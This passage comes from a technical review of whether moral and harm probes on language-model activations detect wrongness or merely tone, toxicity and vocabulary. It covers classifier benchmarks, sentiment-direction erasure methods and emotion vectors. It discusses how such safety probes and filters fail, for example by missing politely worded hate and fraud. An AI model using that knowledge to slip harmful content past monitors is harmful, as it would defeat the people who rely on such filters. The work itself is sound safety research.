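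Perspective can't show whether the direction tracks morality or politeness, because it measures only toxicity. A filter would not score worse for letting through politely worded fraud, and it would score better for blocking harmless swearing. The experiment shows that the direction correlates with toxicity strongly enough to be useful as a filter. The verb list and the phrase scores suggest that some of this correlation comes from polite or rude wording rather than moral content.

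### Slurs, quotations and hate without rude words

Tests of hate-speech classifiers show which kinds of text a toxicity detector is likely to misjudge. HateCheck has 29 sets of short test cases, each testing one ability, such as recognising when someone quotes abuse to criticise it. Röttger and colleagues ran it on four systems from around 2020: two versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets, Perspective's score for identity-based attacks, and a commercial tool called SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

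| Test cases | Hateful? | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing | Yes | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless swearing | No | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate with a slur | Yes | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group | No | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Abuse quoted in order to denounce it | No | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
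| Derogation without explicit abuse | Yes | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |

Harmless swearing caused almost no errors, at least in hate classifiers. Both BERT versions had been trained on offensive or abusive tweets labelled as non-hateful, which is probably how they learned that swearing alone is not hate. A moral probe could likewise learn that swearing alone is not wrong from coarse but permissible sentences in its training data.

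Reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse caused far more errors. Perspective flagged every reclaimed use of three of the five slurs tested, and 84% of the statements that quoted abuse to denounce it. SiftNinja's high scores on the other harmless cases mean little because it rarely flagged anything, catching only 9% of hateful cases. Even so, it flagged most reclaimed slurs.

ToxiGen tests for the opposite error, missing hate that contains no rude words. It has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, all written by GPT-3, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. One hateful example describes a group as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else". Two existing classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, had AUROCs of just 0.57 on the human-rated statements. Hartvigsen and colleagues made some of ToxiGen deliberately difficult by steering GPT-3 towards text that HateBERT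 would misjudge.

After training on ToxiGen, the two classifiers scored 0.96 and 0.93, but neither exceeded 0.71 on any of three collections of hate speech written largely by people. The classifiers may have learned GPT-3's style along with the content.

Implicit hate also exposes a weakness in detoxification tests. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the DExperts method produced 100% safe text on RealToxicityPrompts and 98.5% on ToxiGen. Outputs count as safe based on a toxicity score, so if that score misses politely worded hate, the real gap is larger than 1.5 points.

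### Toxicity and harm probes against keyword baselines

Recent probes can detect toxicity when the obvious words are missing. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* compares a word-count classifier with a probe transferred to Qwen-3B from another model without new toxicity labels. One test removes every example containing any of the 50 most predictive words. Another balances the classes and matches their vocabulary. The last column shows the word-count classifier's above-chance AUROC as a share of the probe's.

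| Toxicity test | Word counts | Probe | Share that word counts reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.904 | 0.951 | 90% |
| Predictive words removed | 0.751 | 0.969 | 54% |
| Vocabulary matched | 0.706 | 0.852 | 59% |

Harder tests show that the probe detects much more than a list of words, although it looks almost unnecessary on the standard test. But it was trained to predict toxicity, so these results don't show whether it would detect a politely worded fraud.

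Simple classifiers can also detect implicit hate. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a linear probe on a frozen embedding model came within two percentage points of the fully fine-tuned model's F1 score on ToxiGen (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). But on two other datasets, the probe did worse than a different model that had been fine-tuned. *HatePrototypes* (2025) reports that average vectors for hateful and harmless text transfer between explicit and implicit hate in two model families.

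Probes for harmful requests have had mixed results on innocent text with alarming words. Wang and colleagues found false alarm rates of 40% to 80% on harmless requests such as "How to kill a Python process". *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) included the same kind of request in its test data and still reported an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless requests, the direction detected about 80% of harmful ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because AUROC does not depend on a particular cut-off, whereas Wang and colleagues counted errors at the probe's own cut-off.

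Punctuation may also have helped some harm probes. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful requests in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while the harmless ones in Alpaca usually don't, and removed final punctuation before training. Otherwise, a probe that reads the last token could separate the two sources without detecting harm.

### Comparing toxicity directions with other directions

*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) interprets toxicity directions in GPT-2 by finding the words they make the model more likely to produce. For the middle-layer directions, these are mostly swear words. If a moral direction made the same words more likely, that would suggest that both directions rely on coarse language.

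Toxicity directions may also capture something broader than toxic language. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the main direction for toxic text closely resembles one for insecure computer code, which can do harm without containing any rude words. The two directions could share harmfulness or some other feature of text that the model's developers trained it to avoid.

The angle between a moral direction and a toxicity direction would be weak evidence of whether they detect the same thing. Llorente-Saguer built two harm directions from the same layer of the same models, one using the last token and the other using the largest value of each coordinate across tokens. The directions were about 73° apart (cosine similarity 0.3), yet each separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to the other's activations. Since two directions can be far apart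 and detect much the same thing, it is better to compare how they classify toxic text that describes no wrong and polite text that does.

### A dataset that crosses toxicity with wrongness

A suitable dataset would describe many acts in four versions each, such as these:

| | Civil | Coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Dan spent the tenant's spare cash, not his own." | "Dan spent the tenant's bloody cash, not his own." |
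| Permissible | "Dan spent his own spare cash, not the tenant's." | "Dan spent his own bloody cash, not the tenant's." |

As with the sentences about Mara's bike, word counts can't separate wrong from permissible here. The sentences in each row differ in one word, which changes how polite the sentence is but not the act it describes. "Bloody" is mild, so a real dataset would need stronger words, with human ratings to confirm that the coarse versions count as toxic.

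Swearing added to a description of a permissible act should not target anyone, because an insult is often a small wrong in itself and would change the moral label as well as the toxicity. Raters should judge wrongness, toxicity and pleasantness separately, because swearing can also make a narrator sound angry.

With the probe's usual cut-off, two differences would measure its reliance on toxicity:

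false alarms from coarseness = share of coarse permissible sentences flagged − share of civil permissible sentences flagged

wrongs missed through politeness = share of coarse wrongs flagged − share of civil wrongs flagged

A probe's sensitivity to toxicity can be measured by how much more often it flags coarse sentences than civil ones, calculated separately for wrongs and for permissible acts. Both differences are 0 for a probe that ignores toxicity and 1 for a perfect toxicity detector. Suppose a probe flags 90% of coarse wrongs, 60% of civil wrongs, 40% of coarse permissible sentences and 10% of civil permissible ones. Both differences are then 0.3. The probe is right on 90% of coarse wrongs and civil permissible sentences, the combinations that toxic online data mostly contain, but on only 60% of the other two.

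HateCheck and ToxiGen could supplement these sentences. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse, which are harmless but tend to be flagged by classifiers, and ToxiGen includes civil statements that demean people. ToxiGen's human-rated statements are the better choice, because its other labels record only whether the prompt was meant to elicit toxic text. In a check of 125 prompts, people judged only 68% of the statements from toxic prompts to be toxic under ordinary sampling, and 40% under the adversarial method.

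The same sentences could test MoralDirection. If its scores depend more on how polite the wording is (the columns) than on whether the act described is wrong (the rows), then much of its success as a filter comes from detecting rudeness.

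## Removing sentiment from activations and testing what remains

Writing sentences that separate wrongness from tone is slow, and the sentences tend to describe petty wrongs. Researchers can instead keep their existing sentences and edit the activations. They find the direction along which a model represents sentiment, remove the component along that direction from every activation, and train a new moral probe on what is left.

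No published study appears to have erased sentiment, valence or toxicity from activations and then retrained a moral or harm probe, so it is unknown how much accuracy the probe would keep. Related experiments show that erasure can work well, but it can also remove information about wrongness along with the targeted feature, or leave much of that feature behind.

### Projecting out one direction

Let v be the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1. Each activation h becomes

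h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v is the sentence's score on the sentiment direction. Subtracting that amount of v from h brings the score to zero for every sentence and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged. If the probe averages over tokens, the researcher can edit each token's activation or just the average, because both give the same vector.

Suppose the average activations of wrong and permissible sentences lie 1.5 units either side of the probe's boundary, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise, and the noise is equal in all directions. The probe's accuracy is then Φ(1.5) = 93.3%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls less than x standard deviations above its mean. If the moral direction has a cosine of 0.6 with v, projecting out v shrinks the separation by a factor of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8:

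1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and Φ(1.2) = 88.5%

The retrained probe keeps 89% of its above-chance accuracy. Other cosines give other results:

| Cosine of moral and sentiment directions | Accuracy after removing sentiment | Accuracy from sentiment alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 92.4% | 67.4% |
| 0.6 | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| 0.8 | 81.6% | 88.5% |
| 0.95 | 68.0% | 92.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 93.3% |

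Removing sentiment can lower accuracy only slightly even when sentiment predicts the label well. At a cosine of 0.6, removing it lowers accuracy by less than five points, yet a probe that used only sentiment would score 81.6%. Sentiment and the remaining information agree on most sentences, so removing either one doesn't reduce accuracy much.

### Erasing everything a linear classifier can find

Whether one projection is enough depends on how the researcher finds v. If v is the weight vector of a logistic regression trained on sentiment labels, positive and negative sentences will usually still have different average activations after the projection, and a second classifier can use the difference. To remove what is left, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier, projects out its weights, trains another on the remainder, and continues until new classifiers do no better than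 guessing the most common label. Each round guarantees only that the latest classifier's direction is gone. *LEACE* (2023) describes using INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's activations. After 20 rounds, which removed 360 dimensions, a new classifier still did better than guessing.

The same paper introduces least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, which needs only one step. It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. (This covers the loss functions in common use, including that of logistic regression.) For a yes-or-no label such as positive or negative sentiment, LEACE comes to

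h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The fraction estimates how much sentiment h contains, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ from h. This edit changes the activations less than any other linear edit that makes the class averages equal. When applied to parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions.

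*MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to plain projection when the activations have zero mean and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. But plain projection offers the same guarantee as LEACE on any data if v points along δ. In that case, a retrained linear probe gains little from LEACE, since both methods remove the same direction. LEACE's smaller edits matter more when the original probe or the rest of the model has to run on the edited activations.

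The guarantee covers only linear predictors, and only text similar to the text used to find δ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the erased property, and that AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the class averages are equal. Suppose that, along some direction after the erasure, every pleasant sentence scores 0, three-quarters of the unpleasant ones score −1, and the rest score +3. Both classes average 0, but a pleasant sentence outscores an unpleasant one 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

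### A sentiment direction from film reviews

The best evidence that sentiment has a removable direction comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*. This is the published version of the 2023 study that tracked "fail" and "doubt" through GPT-2's layers. They filled a one-line film review template with either two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". They then recorded the activation at the adjective and found a direction in three ways:

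- **k-means** sorts the activations into two clusters without seeing any labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's.
- **Logistic regression** learns weights that separate positive reviews from negative ones.
- **Distributed alignment search** (DAS) looks for the direction that most changes the model's verdict when its value is swapped between a positive and a negative review.

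The three directions were nearly the same. The k-means version used just 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, but it also worked on ordinary web text. Words at the extremes of the direction in GPT-2 small matched GPT-4's sentiment labels more than 90% of the time.

Sentiment is also represented at words and punctuation marks that express no emotion. Commas and names such as Walt Disney World and Bashar Assad have scores on the sentiment direction. In one test, a model read a short story about a character who loves parties and another who hates them, then predicted how one of them felt about an invitation. Swapping the model's activations at the phrases about loving and hating parties shifted the prediction by 38%, and swapping them only at the commas and full stops shifted it by 37%. When Tigges and colleagues added 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, the full stops mattered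 more than the phrases. Leaving emotional words out of a sentence's average activation would therefore leave much of the sentiment in place, whereas projecting out the sentiment direction acts on every token.

To measure how much depends on the direction, they used film-review sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b, an open model, already classified correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%. They replaced each token's score on the DAS direction with the average score, at every layer, and accuracy fell to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the share of above-chance accuracy lost was

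(100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 76%

Removing random directions instead changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of the accuracy above chance. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, removing the direction from every token cut accuracy from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% by the same measure.

These figures describe the model's own answers. The direction accounts for most of the model's ability to answer, but perhaps for less of the sentiment that a probe could read. A new probe trained on the edited activations could well score above 62%, because it might find sentiment that the model's answers did not depend on.

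### One direction or 171

Film reviews contain praise and complaint, but descriptions of wrongdoing can also be frightening, sad or disgusting. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built separate directions for several kinds of unpleasantness in 25 open models. On average, their direction for negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust) had a cosine of 0.68 with fear and 0.50 with sadness. Projecting it out would leave about 73% of the length of the fear direction and 87% of the sadness direction, so removing a single direction is not enough to remove unpleasantness in general.

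Removing many emotions at once would be more thorough. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, spread over 100 topics. An emotion's vector is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions. To reduce unrelated variation, the researchers also projected out the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

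Removing all 171 emotion vectors could still leave the most important confound in the activations. Computing the vectors involves subtracting the average over all emotions, which cancels the emotional charge that all the stories share, and a moral probe may rely on that charge. The set also includes a vector for "guilty", which makes the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed", so erasing it would probably remove moral content as well as sentiment.

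*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the emotion vectors may partly represent situations that people happen to describe in emotional terms, such as having few options left, rather than emotions themselves. Projecting activations onto the 171 vectors also misses anything orthogonal to all of them. In Claude Mythos Preview, a feature for unsafe and risky code had cosine similarities of only about 0.13 with the nearest emotion vectors.

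Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, raises a different possibility, that much of the signal comes from vocabulary. Averages of static word vectors distinguished twelve emotions with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 in stories written under a rule against naming the emotion. The stories came from a replication with a smaller model because the originals are not public. The rule excludes the word "desperate" but allows other words associated with desperate situations. One of the original stories about desperation describes a man facing arrest, so erasing the desperation vector might also remove information about crime-related words.

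Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues also changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the emotion vectors responded to how dangerous the dose was. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot be tested on scenarios like this. Nobody knows which part of each vector is emotion, which is situation and which is vocabulary, and this remains a practical difficulty for a moral probe.

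### Losing wrongness along with the tone

A sentiment direction also captures wrongness if tone and wrongness are correlated in the data used to find it. Suppose a model represents the two on perpendicular axes, and on each axis the two class means lie 1.5 standard deviations either side of the midpoint. On sentences where tone and wrongness are unrelated, a wrongness probe can ignore tone and score 93.3%, so removing tone should not lower that score.

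But suppose the researcher computes v as the difference between pleasant and unpleasant sentences in another dataset, where unpleasantness and wrongness have a correlation of r. The unpleasant sentences there are more often wrong, so v tilts towards the wrongness axis. After the researcher projects out v, the only useful information left in an activation is its wrongness minus r times its unpleasantness.

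| Correlation in the data used to find v | Accuracy on balanced sentences after removal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.3% |
| 0.8 | 78.8% |
| 1 | 74.2% |

The probe could classify these sentences without using tone, so the whole drop is an artifact of the method. When r = 1, unpleasant wrongs and pleasant permissible acts both end up at zero, so the new probe can do no better than chance.

The result is worse if valence and morality are perfectly correlated in the moral sentences themselves. Making the average activations of pleasant and unpleasant sentences equal then also equalizes those of permissible and wrong sentences, and by LEACE's theorem a linear probe can do no better than guess. Valence and morality correlated at 1.00 in Cho and colleagues' original sentences, so erasing valence there would leave a linear probe almost nothing to detect, even if the model distinguished right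 from wrong perfectly. A variant called SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses, erases one label while preserving the activations' covariance with another. It can't help here because the two labels are identical, so the same covariance would have to be both zero and unchanged.

Researchers can avoid much of this by finding v in text with no moral content, such as good and bad news. Or they can compare pleasant with unpleasant sentences separately among wrong acts and among permissible ones, then erase the average difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes a constraint of this kind within each class of the main task. In the example above, either approach would recover the tone axis exactly, but the second needs some pleasant sentences about wrong acts and some unpleasant sentences about permissible ones.

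The measured overlap with sentiment also depends on the comparison sentences. Tagliabue and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between pain and negative emotion when they compared both with neutral sentences. The cosine was 0.14 when the comparison pool included frightening and unpleasant sentences, because the subtraction had already removed much of what the two share. If a moral direction had these cosines with sentiment, accuracy after removal in the first worked example would be 83.1% for a cosine of 0.77 and 93.1% for 0.14.

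### Tone that survives the removal

The opposite error can make a probe that detects only tone appear to detect wrongness. In the first worked example, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.5% because the probe's direction had a cosine of 0.6 with v. The calculation would be the same if the rest of that direction represented grief or disgust instead of wrongness, so the 88.5% doesn't show that the remaining information is moral.

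Projecting out an imprecise estimate of v also leaves some of the tone signal in the activations. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the six moral-foundation probes on 200 random resamples of their 32 training pairs. In OLMo-2 1B, the new directions had average cosines of 0.74 to 0.85 with the originals, depending on the layer and the foundation. A sentiment direction based on so few sentences would probably be about as noisy. If its cosine with the true direction were 0.8, projecting it out would leave 60% of the tone signal. The accuracy of a probe that uses only tone would then fall from 93.3% to 81.6%, whereas complete removal would reduce it to 50%.

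Retraining a probe can restore its accuracy after the direction it used has been projected out. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an average accuracy of 90%. They then projected out each probe's weights and trained new probes on what remained, which were again highly accurate. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they removed classifier weights rather than the difference between class averages. The remaining information may also not concern harm, because the harmless examples came from Alpaca and probably differed from the harmful requests in phrasing too.

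Cho and colleagues similarly found that projecting out their moral direction did not reliably change the moral ratings that models gave, so they reversed the component instead, using h − 2(h·v)v. In Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. They suggest that projection may have been unreliable because the model stores moral information redundantly. Another possible reason is that they edited one layer at a time, whereas Tigges and colleagues edited every layer.

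### Running the test on a moral probe

*LEACE* includes an experiment with the same structure, but with gender and profession in place of sentiment and morality. It erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap in how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the reduction. The refitted classifier presumably used other features that differ between men and women within a profession.

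A retrained moral probe could become dependent on tone again in the same way. Three checks would make its accuracy easier to interpret:

1. Train a new sentiment classifier on the edited activations, using a different kind of text from the one that supplied v. If it beats chance, some tone has survived.
2. Train and test a moral probe on a small set of sentences in which tone and wrongness are balanced, such as the ones about Mara's bike, before and after the removal. If its accuracy falls, the removal has probably taken out wrongness too.
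3. Remove the same number of random directions. Removing 171 of OLMo-2 1B's 2,048 dimensions at random would cost the probe in the first worked example less than one point.

Most of the material for a first attempt already exists. Reblitz-Richardson's sentiment pairs, such as "excellent food" and "terrible food", describe no wrongdoing and were written for the same model as the compositional moral pairs. A researcher could use them to find v, erase it, and retest the moral probe on categories left out of training. If the probe relies on the tone of words such as "protect" and "humiliate", its score should fall well below the original 0.848. If the score hardly changes, the first check becomes essential, because adjectives about food may not capture the kind of unpleasantness in "humiliate".
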